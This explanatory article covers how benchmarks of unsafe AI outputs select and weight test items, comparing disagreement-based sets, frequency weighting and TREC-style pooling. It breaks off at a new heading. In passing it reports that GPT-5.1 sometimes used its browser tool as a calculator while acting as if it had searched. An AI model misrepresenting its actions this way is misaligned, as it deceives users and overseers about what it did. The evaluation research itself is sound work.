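# Disagreement-based and frequency-weighted evaluation sets for benchmarks of unsafe model outputs

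## What a benchmark of unsafe outputs is asked to measure

A benchmark of unsafe outputs is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, used to measure how an AI system behaves when a conversation could lead to harm. The system responds to every case, a person or another model judges whether each response is unsafe, and the scoring rule turns the verdicts into a number. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, on subjects from toxic language and social bias to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a system's safeguards. Benchmark scores influence testing before release, procurement guidelines and the model cards that developers publish with their systems, though *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that people rarely check what the scores measure.

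Benchmark builders can think of far more cases than they can run and label. Some choose cases on which systems disagree, or on which the people labeling the outputs disagree. Others sample cases in proportion to how often they occur in use. The same system can score very differently on the two kinds of set, and how useful each score is depends on what the person using it wants to know.

### From one response to a score

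Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her blood pressure has been normal for a month and asks whether she can stop taking her tablets. The chatbot says yes and gives her a two-week schedule for reducing the dose, without mentioning a doctor. This response is unsafe under the rules of AILuminate, a chatbot benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). On medical, legal, financial and electoral matters, the benchmark's raters check only whether a response gives advice and whether it includes a disclaimer. The same schedule with a line telling her to ask her doctor first would pass, even if it were dangerous, because the raters do not assess accuracy.

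An item is one test case, usually a user's prompt or a conversation, to which a system responds. The safety label applies to the response, and Ghosh and colleagues tell their raters to evaluate responses and not prompts. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, 57% of the 1,993 prompts were unsafe, compared with 45% of four models' final responses. One system may therefore fail an item that another passes.

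The judge is the person or model that decides whether a response is unsafe. The gold label is the label that scorers treat as correct, though it can be wrong. MLCommons had three people label each response in a sample and took the majority verdict, then used those labels to fine-tune some of the language models that together judge the full set automatically. Ghosh and colleagues designed this automatic judge to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, even though this meant flagging many safe ones, and they expect it to report more failures than there are.

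The evaluation set is the fixed collection of items on which evaluators score the systems, such as the 12,000 prompts in AILuminate's official set. The target population is the larger group of cases about which an evaluator wants to draw a conclusion, such as a product's conversations in a given month. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals are wider for generalized accuracy because they must account for chance in which questions were included in the set. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

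Even that wider universe contains only questions like those in the benchmark. Three contractors supplied AILuminate's prompts to order, hazard by hazard. Statistics can generalize a score from these 12,000 prompts to all the prompts the same contractors might have supplied, but not to what a product's users type. Generalizing to users depends on representativeness, meaning how closely the set, after any weighting, matches the target population. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) urges benchmark authors to state the population and the decision they have in mind. It also cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning items that were easy to get.

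### Estimating, ranking and discovering

A developer about to release a chatbot wants to estimate how often it will give an unsafe response. The estimate has to be right in absolute terms because the developer will multiply it by traffic. At ten million conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.01% means 1,000 unsafe responses, and 0.1% means 10,000.

A benchmark used for ranking only has to show which systems fail less often. That is enough for a buyer choosing between two chatbots, or for the organisers of a shared task, in which several teams run their systems on the same items and are scored against the same labels. An error that inflates every system's score to a similar degree has little effect on the ranking. Ghosh and colleagues rely on this for most of their grades, which compare a system with a reference system scored by the same over-strict judge. "Very Good", for instance, requires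 at most half the reference system's failure rate. Only the top grade has an absolute threshold, 0.1% unsafe responses.

Ranking requires items that tell systems apart, and many sets have too few of them. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the items in a set of adversarial dialogues from Anthropic. The order also depends on the set. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of the same capability mostly agreed on the order, while benchmarks of refusal, safety detection or bias often produced unrelated or even opposite orders. The study does not identify a cause, but "safety" may cover several separate things. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) likewise found that rankings changed with the choice of benchmark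 for AI agents, and advises evaluators to tie their claims to a stated population.

Evaluators also look for unknown failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give an example from OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI had no category for this "calculator hacking", so no existing test counted it. The team later showed that an open-ended audit of responses to ordinary conversations would have found it before release, though they consider this limited evidence of what such audits can catch, because it is only one behaviour and a fairly common one.

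Most benchmarks are not designed to find unforeseen risks. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of their 210 benchmarks as tests of predefined risks with predetermined triggers, and only two as attempts to find wholly unforeseen ones. NIST's ARIA programme supplements model testing with red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and with field testing by human users. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, both methods can reveal effects not known in advance.

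### The weighted failure rate

For estimating and ranking, nearly every benchmark score is some version of one formula. Number the items in the evaluation set, and let uᵢ be 1 if the system's output on item i is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Give each item a weight wᵢ, with all the weights summing to 1. The weighted failure rate is

R = Σ wᵢuᵢ

If each of the n items has weight 1/n, R is the share of items the system fails, which is AILuminate's score.

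Builders who don't mention weights have in effect set them all equal. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, averages results from five benchmarks into a single score, which people commonly read as a measurement of model safety, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. If the five benchmarks count equally, an item from a benchmark of 100 items has a weight of 1/500, and an item from a benchmark of 1,000 has a weight of 1/5,000. The second item counts a tenth as much as the first, though perhaps nobody decided that it should.

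The formula also leaves out severity, which is how much harm an unsafe output would do if it occurred. The advice about blood pressure tablets and a working recipe for nerve gas both have uᵢ = 1. Builders can include severity in the weights, but then R is no longer a plain failure rate. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity.

The choice of items alone can change R greatly. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 16.9% of those about violence and 0.0% of those about non-violent wrongdoing. In production, the two kinds of failure were about equally common, at 13.7 and 11.4 per 100,000 assistant turns. Each figure weights its items equally, so weighting doesn't explain the differences. The rate on the selected prompts was more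 than a thousand times the production rate for violence, while the failures in non-violent wrongdoing seen in production did not appear on the selected prompts at all.

Weights can do as much with the items held fixed. Yu and colleagues took the share of prompts that models did not refuse in four categories of a benchmark, AIR-Bench 2024. They multiplied each share by how often the category turns up in WildChat, a public collection of about a million real chatbot exchanges. Rescaling those frequencies so that they sum to 1 turns them into weights:

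| Category | Equal weight | Weight by frequency | Claude 3 Opus, non-refusals | Llama 3 8B, non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 25% | 85.8% | 31.2% | 19.8% |
| Violence and extremism | 25% | 11.4% | 17.2% | 20.7% |
| Hate and toxicity | 25% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| Self-harm | 25% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 10.0% |

With equal weights, R is 14.9% for Claude 3 Opus and 17.1% for Llama 3 8B, so Claude looks safer. With frequency weights, R is 28.9% for Claude and 19.8% for Llama. The order reverses because sexual content now almost entirely determines R. Yu and colleagues write that their adjustment preserves the ranking of models. That is true within a single category, where every model's figure gets the same multiplier, but need not be true of a total across categories. These numbers are only illustrative, because both models date from 2024, a response that is not a refusal may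 still be harmless, and WildChat's users do not represent all users.

### Two designs, and a common third

A disagreement-based set consists of contested items. In system disagreement, some systems respond safely to an item and others unsafely. In annotator disagreement, people give the same output different safety labels. The reason to choose items by system disagreement is to save effort. An item on which two systems get the same verdict adds the same amount to R for both, so it does not affect the difference between their scores. Spagliardi and colleagues hold that only items on which models disagree help to rank them. A builder can pool the outputs of several systems, score each candidate item for disagreement and keep those with the highest scores. R on the resulting set is then a failure rate on contested cases, which may be far from the failure rate in use.

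In a frequency-weighted set, the builder samples or weights items in proportion to how often such cases occur. Williams and colleagues draw user turns at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and have the new model write the next response, so that R estimates how often it will fail once people use it. Nearly all the responses to be judged are therefore harmless. Among the kinds of disallowed content that they tracked, GPT-5.4's production rates ranged from 3.7 per 100,000 turns for self-harm to 110.2 for sexual content. At those rates, a judge has to go through about 900 turns to find one failure of the most common kind and about 27,000 to find one of the rarest kind. A severe failure that is rarer still may never appear in the sample.

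Many sets follow neither design. AILuminate uses a quota of 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazard categories and weights every prompt equally. R is then the failure rate in a hypothetical population where requests about child sexual exploitation are exactly as common as requests for medical, legal, financial or electoral advice. No product has traffic like this, but the quota gives every hazard 1,000 tests, however rarely it comes up, which is enough for Ghosh and colleagues to grade each category separately.

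A small invented case allows a direct comparison of the designs. Take a pool of 100,000 conversations from one product, and two systems, A and B, that respond to all of them:

| Outcome | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Both A and B unsafe | 100 |
| Only A unsafe | 60 |
| Only B unsafe | 40 |
| Neither unsafe | 99,800 |

System A fails on 0.16% of the pool and system B on 0.14%, so B is slightly safer. Shared failures are conversations on which every system used to build an evaluation set responds unsafely. If a builder uses A and B, these are the conversations on which both are unsafe, and those on which only one is unsafe are cases of system disagreement. A builder who can label only a few hundred conversations does not know beforehand which row each belongs to.

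## How shared tasks collect items and labels

Organisers of search evaluations faced the same difficulty long before chatbots existed. A collection may hold a million documents, of which a few hundred are relevant to a given request, and nobody can read the whole collection to find them. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of shared tasks that NIST has organised since 1992, therefore uses pooling, which means labelling only documents that the competing systems return. Researchers have studied the weaknesses of pooling closely, and several also appear in collections of hateful or unsafe text.

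### Pooling at TREC

A TREC test collection consists of documents, topics and relevance judgments. A topic is a written statement of what a searcher wants. It corresponds to an item in a safety benchmark because each system responds to it. A relevance judgment is a gold label that records whether one document is relevant to one topic. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) explains that the judgments cost more than any other part of the collection. The first test collections had a label for every document on every topic, which was possible with 1,400 abstracts but not with a million news articles.

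For each topic, every system submits a list of documents, ranked from most to least likely to be relevant. The organisers take the top d documents from each list, where d is often 100, and merge them into a pool without duplicates. Human assessors then read every document in the pool and label its relevance. Every document outside the pool counts as irrelevant, although no assessor has read it.

Pooling greatly reduces the number of documents assessors have to read. In 2005, two TREC tasks shared a collection of 1,033,461 news articles, and the organisers pooled the top 55 documents from each of 50 submissions. If the submissions had not overlapped, assessors would have had 2,750 documents to read per topic. The average was 756, or 0.07% of the collection.

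Systems usually receive a score called average precision. Calculating it means going down a system's list, noting at each relevant document what share of the documents so far are relevant, adding up these shares, and dividing by the number of relevant documents known for the topic. If a topic has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and third, its average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. The system's final score is the mean over all topics.

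This score can penalise a system that did not contribute to the pool. In an invented example, Systems 1 and 2 contribute their top three documents on a topic, and the assessors find D1, D2 and D4 relevant. System 3, evaluated a year later, ranks D6 first. D6 is also relevant, but no assessor has seen it.

| System | Top three documents | Score with pooled labels | Score with complete labels |
|---|---|---|---|
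| 1 | D1, D2, D3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | D2, D4, D5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 (not in the pool) | D6, D2, D7 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The three systems tie when the labels are complete, but with the pooled labels system 3 gets a quarter of the others' score, because D6 counts as a mistake and also halves the credit for D2 below it. If system 3 had contributed to the pool, the assessors would have read D6 and the three systems would still have tied.

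Comparisons between systems that contributed to the pool are more reliable. Systems 1 and 2 both score too high with the pooled labels, but they still tie. Buckley and colleagues expect comparisons among pooled systems to hold even on collections with biased labels. They add that a new system that beats the published results is probably better, since the missing labels lower its score. The greater danger is that a good new method shows no improvement and its developers abandon it.

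### What small pools leave out

Researchers can estimate the penalty without waiting for a new system. Justin Zobel devised a method in 1998, and Buckley and colleagues use a stricter version that they call the "leave out uniques" test. They take one team that contributed to the pool, delete from the labels every relevant document that only this team found, and score its submissions again. The drop in score approximates how much lower the team would have scored if it had not contributed.

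On most TREC collections the loss is small. It averaged 0.8% on the main collection of the eighth TREC and 1.1% on a web collection a year later, and scores change by about as much when different assessors label the documents. The loss was larger on two cross-language collections, at 6.3% and 8.0%. Buckley and colleagues attribute this to low participation in some of the languages, which meant that few systems were searching for the relevant documents.

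One submission to the 2005 news collection, from the company Sabir Research, was an outlier. Its score would have fallen by nearly a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202, if its documents had been left out of the pool. Most systems start from the words of the topic, but Sabir's built its queries from the 250 most frequent terms in documents already known to be relevant in an older collection. Its score was only slightly above the median, yet 405 of the 2,750 documents it added to the pools across all 50 topics were relevant documents that no other submission had contributed.

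Buckley and colleagues traced the loss to the words in the topics' titles. They measured how often a title word occurs in the documents labelled relevant. For the same 50 topics, the figure was 58.8% in the older collection, which was half the size, and 71.9% in the new one, with a rise for 48 of the topics. Among the relevant documents that only Sabir had found, it was 53.0%. The two collections also differed in their sources and assessors, but Buckley and colleagues think these differences are unlikely to explain the rise.

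Their explanation is that most search systems rank documents containing the title words first. A larger collection holds more such documents, and at a depth of 55 they crowd other kinds of relevant document out of the pool. A pool deep enough for half a million documents can therefore be too shallow for a million, and assessors who read as many documents as before may still produce a biased set of labels.

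The "leave out uniques" test can reveal a relevant document only if at least one contributor found it, and contributors that use similar methods miss the same ones. In 2005, the average loss on the test was a modest 3.9% for TREC's Terabyte Track, which used 25 million web pages. But a title word occurred in about nine out of ten of the documents labelled relevant. Nearly all the submissions searched for title words, so leaving one team out removed few documents that the others had not found.

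In 2006 the track's organisers therefore looked beyond the top of the rankings. *The TREC 2006 Terabyte Track* (Büttcher, Clarke and Soboroff, 2006) describes a standard pool to a depth of 50, plus a random sample of about 200 further documents per topic. The deepest rank sampled ranged from 57 to 1,252, depending on the topic. The organisers also encouraged manual searches, which tend to find documents that automatic systems miss, and offered a prize to the group that contributed the largest number of relevant documents nobody else had found. Sabir Research won with 222 such documents.

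The ordinary score does not work on a sample, because most of the documents that the sample skips have no label, so the organisers used a formula that estimates average precision from the existing labels. Büttcher and colleagues report both scores for one automatic submission from each of 20 groups. The top two and bottom seven submissions keep the same rank under both scores. In between, IBM's submission falls from third on the pool to eighth on the sample, and the University of Milan's rises from twelfth to seventh. Soboroff (2007), in *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments in the TREC 2006 Terabyte Track*, concludes that the sample ranks systems "somewhat differently than the pool". Some of the movement may be chance, because many mid-table scores are close together and sampling adds noise. The pool still reliably distinguished strong systems from weak ones, but it was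 less reliable for systems of similar quality.

### Judging first what separates the systems

Finding out only which of two search engines is better takes far fewer labels, because a document that both engines rank in the same place provides little information about the difference between them. *Minimal Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Carterette, Allan and Sitaraman, 2006) therefore presents a procedure that picks the next document to label by how much its label could change the comparison.

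They start from the difference between two systems' average precision. Let xᵢ be 1 if document i is relevant and 0 if it is not, and let R be the number of relevant documents. The difference is then

ΔAP = (1/R) Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of documents, including each document paired with itself, and

cᵢⱼ = 1/max(rank₁(i), rank₁(j)) − 1/max(rank₂(i), rank₂(j))

Here rank₁ and rank₂ are a document's places in the two lists. For a document paired with itself, c is the difference between 1/rank₁ and 1/rank₂. If the document comes first in one list and fiftieth in the other, c is 1 − 0.02, or 0.98. If it comes third in both, c is zero.

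For each unlabelled document, the algorithm calculates how much evidence of a difference between two systems the document would add if it were relevant, and how much doubt it would remove if it were irrelevant. It multiplies each amount by the probability of that outcome and sends the assessor the document with the highest result. Each new label changes the values of the remaining documents, so the algorithm recalculates them before the next judgment. It stops when at least 95% of the possible ways to label the remaining documents would leave the same system ahead, assuming each document has a 50% chance of being relevant. With more than two systems, the algorithm picks the document with the highest value for any pair.

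Carterette and colleagues tried this with eight search systems and 60 new topics. Six annotators made 2,200 judgments in two and a half hours, whereas a pool of depth 100 would have required 18,537. The resulting ranking matched the one from 200 older topics with full labels, except that the two weakest systems swapped places. The algorithm had reached the correct ranking after 250 judgments, although its estimated confidence was then only 71%.

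The scores were much less accurate than the order. On the older topics, the best system scored 0.296 and the worst 0.109. On the new topics, the same two systems had expected scores of 0.194 and 0.162. Most documents had no label, and the algorithm treated each of these as half relevant whichever system returned it, which pushed the scores closer together.

TREC's 2007 Million Query Track later compared this approach with random sampling, as Carterette, Pavlu and colleagues report in *Evaluation Over Thousands of Queries*. Ten groups entered 24 submissions. For some topics, assessors judged the documents that best separated the submissions. For others, they judged documents drawn at random with known inclusion probabilities, which let the organisers correct for the oversampling of highly ranked documents. Both methods used 40 judgments per topic.

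The researchers then asked how many topics each method needs before real differences between the systems account for 95% of the variation in the results. For the ranking, the minimal test collection needed 40 topics and the random sample needed 85. For the scores, the minimal test collection needed 170 and the random sample needed 152. This test also favors the minimal test collection because it measures only stability, and a stable score can be wrong. One IBM submission scored 0.108 on the minimal test collection and 0.312 on the random sample. On 149 older topics with much deeper labels, it scored 0.314. The comparison is approximate because the topics differed, but the choice of topics is unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

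Some other ways of saving labels are less fair to the submissions. In one, the assessor mostly gets the next document from the submission that has most often supplied relevant documents so far. Voorhees (2020), in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, tested such a method with about 300 judgments per topic. On one topic with 324 relevant documents, a single submission had 98 relevant documents in its top 100. A third of the relevant documents that the method found came from that submission, which crowded out the others. This is worse than the usual bias of pooling because it also harms systems that contributed. Voorhees concludes that the aim should be an unbiased set of relevant documents, even if the same budget could find a larger set. The same caution applies to anyone who collects unsafe outputs by repeatedly returning to the model or type of prompt that has produced the most failures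 so far.

Carterette (2007), in *Robust Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, warns that labels from low-cost methods can significantly bias the evaluation of systems that did not contribute documents. If such a system returns none of the labelled documents, its score depends entirely on what the evaluator assumes about the unlabelled ones.

### Pooling applied to hate speech

Hate speech, like relevant documents in a search collection, is rare, and people disagree about what counts. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, cite an estimate that less than 3% of posts on Twitter are hateful. At that rate, anyone who labels random posts will spend over 97% of the budget on posts that are not hateful. Many earlier dataset builders avoided this by collecting only posts that contained words from a list of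 slurs and insults, which gave them plenty of hate speech but excluded any that didn't use those words.

Rahman and colleagues describe the choice of sampling method as a trade-off between prevalence and coverage. Prevalence is the share of posts in the dataset, rather than on Twitter as a whole, that are hateful. The higher it is, the less of the labelling budget goes to posts that aren't hateful. Coverage is the range of forms of hate that the dataset includes. Selecting posts with a word list raises prevalence but reduces coverage. Random sampling can in principle cover every form of hate, but few dataset builders can afford to label as many posts as that would take.

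Their pooling algorithm works as follows:

1. Collect a large random sample of tweets, with no keyword filter.
2. Train five kinds of classifier on each of five earlier hate speech datasets, which gives 25 models.
3. Let every model score every tweet for how likely it is to be hateful.
4. Put a tweet into the pool if at least one model's score reaches a threshold t.
5. Draw as many tweets at random from the pool as the budget allows, and have people label them.

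The random draw in the last step departs from TREC, where assessors judge everything in the pool. Rahman and colleagues first tried labelling only the tweets with the highest scores, and found that these were less varied than hate on Twitter generally. A lower threshold adds variety by including tweets with lower model scores, but it also lets in more harmless tweets.

Three workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk labelled each tweet. The researchers discarded 274 of the 4,999 tweets because the workers' answers were inconsistent, which left 4,725. About 667 of these (14.12%) were hateful. If 3% of randomly sampled tweets were hateful, the workers would have had to label more than 22,000 to find that many.

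To measure coverage, Rahman and colleagues count how many hateful tweets contain none of the words on a standard list. If N is the number of hateful tweets in a dataset, and H is the number of those that contain a listed word, then

relative coverage = 100 × (N − H)/H

Their dataset reaches 14.60%. The best earlier dataset, which Founta and colleagues built by combining keywords with random sampling, reached 10.40%. Datasets built only with keywords score zero. Because the formula divides by H rather than N, the share of hateful tweets that lack a listed word is lower than 14.60%, at about 12.7% (85 of 667).

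The two percentages also don't reflect the datasets' different sizes. Founta and colleagues' dataset has 91,951 tweets, of which 4.96% are hateful, so it contains about 430 hateful tweets without a listed word, five times as many as the pooled dataset. But the main gain from pooling was efficiency, because it found about 18 such tweets for every 1,000 labelled, while the earlier method found fewer than five.

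The extra coverage makes it possible to measure how well hate speech detectors find hateful tweets that contain no listed word, which a dataset collected by keyword could not do. On the test set, the best of three detectors found 55% of the hateful tweets that contained a listed word and 27% of those that did not. The second figure is very uncertain because it represents only four tweets out of 15.

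If none of the 25 models that select the pool recognises a form of hate, tweets of that form cannot enter the dataset, and later weighting cannot correct for their absence. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they depend on earlier datasets, all but one of which their comparison lists as keyword collections. But they argue that a trained model learns associations with words beyond the original list, and the 85 tweets show that this happens. Measuring how much hate the models missed would require labelling a random sample of the tweets that scored below the threshold, much as the Terabyte Track sampled documents from below its pool.

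The researchers also tested a method that needs no earlier datasets. It trains a classifier on a few labelled examples, has people label the tweets that the classifier scores as most likely to be hateful, and then retrains the classifier. This found about 80% of the hateful tweets with half the number of labels. But the test used only tweets already in the pool, so it could not reveal forms of hate missing from the pool.

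### Quotas and past failures in current safety benchmarks

AILuminate had contractors supply a quota of prompts for each hazard instead of pooling outputs, so no developer gains or loses by having contributed to a pool. However, the benchmark cannot test for a type of harm that is missing from the hazard list, or for a way of requesting harmful output that no contractor thought of. In this respect it is closer to a hate speech dataset made from a word list than to one made by pooling, though a hazard category is much broader than a word.

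Quotas also do little to raise the share of responses that are unsafe. If a system fails on 1% of the prompts in a category, evaluators must judge 1,000 responses to find about ten unsafe ones. AILuminate can handle this many responses because language models do most of the judging. TREC's assessors judged 2.2 documents a minute in 2005, according to Carterette and colleagues. At that speed, one person would need about 91 hours to judge a single system's 12,000 responses. Automatic judges have weakened the original reason for pooling, the cost of human labels, at least where evaluators accept the judges' errors.

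TREC set a precedent for equal weights by counting every topic the same in the final score. For 2005, the organisers chose 50 topics on which earlier systems had done badly. An average over such topics helps compare systems on hard searches, but it does not estimate how well a system serves ordinary users. AILuminate's total score, which uses equal quotas, has the same limitation.

The Million Query Track came closer to ordinary use by drawing 10,000 queries from a search engine's logs. But assessors could choose each query from a list of ten, and Carterette and colleagues suspect that they preferred queries whose meaning was clear. Letting labelers skip difficult items can make a representative sample unrepresentative.

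OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are closer to a pool, because they come from the failures of earlier models. Unlike at TREC, a judge labels a new chatbot's response to every prompt, so no response counts as safe merely because nobody has read it. The choice of prompts still puts the systems that supplied the failures at a disadvantage and makes newcomers look better than they are, whereas TREC puts newcomers at a disadvantage by giving systems credit for returning documents from the pool.

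The invented pool of 100,000 conversations illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose a builder finds all 200 conversations on which system A or system B is unsafe and uses them as the evaluation set. A third system, C, is unsafe on 150 of the 100,000 conversations, but the set includes only 50 of those.

| System | Failure rate in all 100,000 conversations | Failure rate on the 200 selected |
|---|---|---|
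| A | 0.16% | 80% |
| B | 0.14% | 70% |
| C | 0.15% | 25% |

System C looks by far the safest, although it is really slightly worse than B. If C had also contributed conversations, the set would have had 300, and the failure rates would have been 53% for A, 47% for B and 50% for C. These rates would still be hundreds of times too high, but they would rank the systems correctly.

GPT-5.4's results on the Challenging Prompts fit this pattern in one category, non-violent wrongdoing, where it failed in production but never on the selected prompts. Its remaining failures may have been on prompts that earlier models handled well. Training on similar prompts could also explain the result, and the two figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

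## Choosing items on which systems disagree

Suppose a builder runs systems A and B on all 100,000 conversations in the invented pool, judges every response, and keeps only the 100 conversations on which one system was unsafe and the other safe. A fails on 60 of these and B on 40, so their failure rates on this set are 60% and 40%, compared with true rates of 0.16% and 0.14% across the pool. The set inflates A's rate 375-fold and B's 286-fold. It still ranks the two systems correctly, and A has 20 more failures than B, as in the whole pool.

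### Why the comparison survives

The same holds for any two systems. Let s be the number of items that both systems fail, a the number that only A fails, and b the number that only B fails. In the pool, A has s + a failures and B has s + b, so the difference is

(s + a) − (s + b) = a − b

A fails on a of the disputed items and B fails on b, so the difference in failures is again a − b. To get the difference in failure rates, the builder divides by the N items in the pool, not the a + b items in the set. In the example, dividing by the pool gives 20/100,000, or 0.02 percentage points, while dividing by the set would give 20/100, or 20 points.

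The same is true of weighted scores, as long as the disputed items keep their original weights. With more than two systems, the builder can remove every item on which they all agree without changing the difference between any pair.

The disputed set excludes failures that both systems share. If A and B shared 10,000 failures instead of 100, their rates in the pool would be 10.06% and 10.04%, but the disputed set would contain the same 100 items and give the same rates of 60% and 40%. Two systems' rates on such a set always sum to 100%, so they don't measure how safe either system is.

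The disputed items are also enough to check whether the difference could be due to chance. McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two systems on the same items, uses only these items. If A and B were equally safe, each disputed item would be like a fair coin toss, and 100 tosses split 60–40 or more unevenly about 6% of the time. Even 100,000 conversations are therefore weak evidence that B is safer than A.

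The builder had to judge 200,000 responses to find the disputed items. The set saves work only if the builder reuses it on other systems or has an easier way to predict where systems will disagree.

### A system that did not help to choose the items

The guarantee does not hold when the set is reused on new systems. Suppose someone tests a third system, C, after the builder has fixed the set. This C is worse than the one in the pooling example. It is unsafe on all 100 shared failures and on 300 conversations that both A and B handled safely, but safe on the 100 disputed items.

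| System | Failures in the pool | Failure rate in the pool | Failure rate on the disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 0.16% | 60% |
| B | 140 | 0.14% | 40% |
| C | 400 | 0.40% | 0% |

C gets a perfect score even though it fails at least two and a half times as often as either of the others. Testing on all 200 conversations on which A or B was unsafe would have been slightly less misleading. C fails half of those 200, because they include the shared failures, but it would still have looked like the safest system.

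Two groups of items cause the error. Call a failure of C "new" if A and B were both safe on that item, and call a shared failure of A and B "fixed" if C responds to it safely. Then

(C's failures − A's failures) in the pool = (C's failures − A's failures) on the disputed items + new − fixed

In the example, 240 = (0 − 60) + 300 − 0. The disputed set ranks a new system correctly only if new and fixed failures are few or roughly cancel out.

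The disputed set can also hide an improvement. A system that fixed all 100 shared failures and was unsafe on only 50 of the disputed items would fail on 0.05% of the pool, about a third of A's and B's rates. On the disputed set, it would fail on 50% of the items and rank between A and B.

If the builder instead runs C on the whole pool and reselects the items, the three systems disagree on 400 items. C fails 75% of them, A 15% and B 10%, which is the correct order. But this requires judging C's responses to all 100,000 conversations, which is the work the set was meant to avoid. The minimal test collections tried at TREC are less reliable for new systems for the same reason.

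### How often models fail on the same items

How badly a disputed set misleads in practice depends on whether new models resemble C or mostly fail where earlier models failed. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) ran seven open-weight models on 6,000 prompts, about half of them malicious. Another model judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent.

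| Models that responded unsafely | Prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 5,491 |
| Exactly one | 159 |
| Two to six | 332 |
| All seven | 18 |

The models gave 1,535 unsafe responses to 509 prompts, so a prompt that made any model fail made about three fail on average. If the models had failed independently of one another, their failures would have been spread over nearly 1,400 prompts. Some clustering is unsurprising, because harmless prompts rarely make any model fail.

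A set of disputed prompts would keep 491 of the 509 prompts and leave out the 18 that every model failed on. Those 18 make up about 8% of an average model's failures, but a fifth of the failures of the safest model, Qwen 2.5 14B, which failed on only about 90 prompts. Such a set can therefore miss a larger share of a safer model's failures.

If a builder had chosen the prompts using six of the seven models, on average about a tenth of the remaining model's failures would have been on prompts that all six handled safely. For C, the share is three quarters. The choice of models also matters, because on 43 prompts all three models of Google's Gemma family failed and no other model did. A set built only with the other two families, Llama and Qwen, would have left out all 43, which make up more than a tenth of each Gemma model's failures. These results come from seven small models. The two people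 who checked a sample of the responses disagreed on 7% of them, so some of the failures unique to one model may be labelling errors.

Most other measurements of overlapping failures use questions with right and wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

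Here c_obs is the share of items on which two systems both succeed or both fail, and c_exp is the share expected if their failures were independent. If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of items that the systems get right, c_exp = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). A and B agree on 99.90% of the pool, but independent systems with their failure rates would agree on 99.70%, so k is 0.67. Between C and each of the other two systems, k is about 0.36. C's failures overlap with theirs far more than expected by chance, yet C still ranks first on the disputed set. A clearly positive k therefore doesn't guarantee that a set will work for a new system.

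Goel and colleagues also take into account which wrong answer a model gives and how confident it is. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion from two leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% on the other, compared with 13% by chance. These percentages don't measure how often two models are both wrong, which matters more for a safety test where the only verdicts are safe and unsafe.

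Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, include joint failure in their measure. They divide the number of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong, then correct for chance. A and B would score 0.50 on the pool. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the average score was 0.17 for the pairs whose free-form writing was most similar in structure and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. Both averages are well above chance, but there are still many items on which one model fails and another does not.

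Including models from different families may therefore make more failures show up as disputed items, though the evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports no clear difference between pairs within a family and other pairs on numerical estimates, where nearly all the models erred on the same questions. Differences in ability may matter more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. The errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 for those of a leading model and an open-weight model. A builder could add weaker models, but many of the resulting items would distinguish weak models from strong ones and be of little use for comparing the strong ones.

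Shared failures become rarer as the builder adds models. When 15 models answered questions about Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), only 1.6% of the questions were missed by all 15. The few shared failures that remain can be serious, and selection by disagreement would discard them. For example, all seven medical AI systems tested in *ClinEdge* (2026) missed the same second fracture on a hip X-ray.

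It would also discard some mistakes in the gold labels. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong for six of 198 science questions, but the automatic marking was mistaken in two of the six. The builder has already judged the shared failures, so having people check them and reporting the genuine ones separately takes little extra work.

### Scoring disagreement among many models

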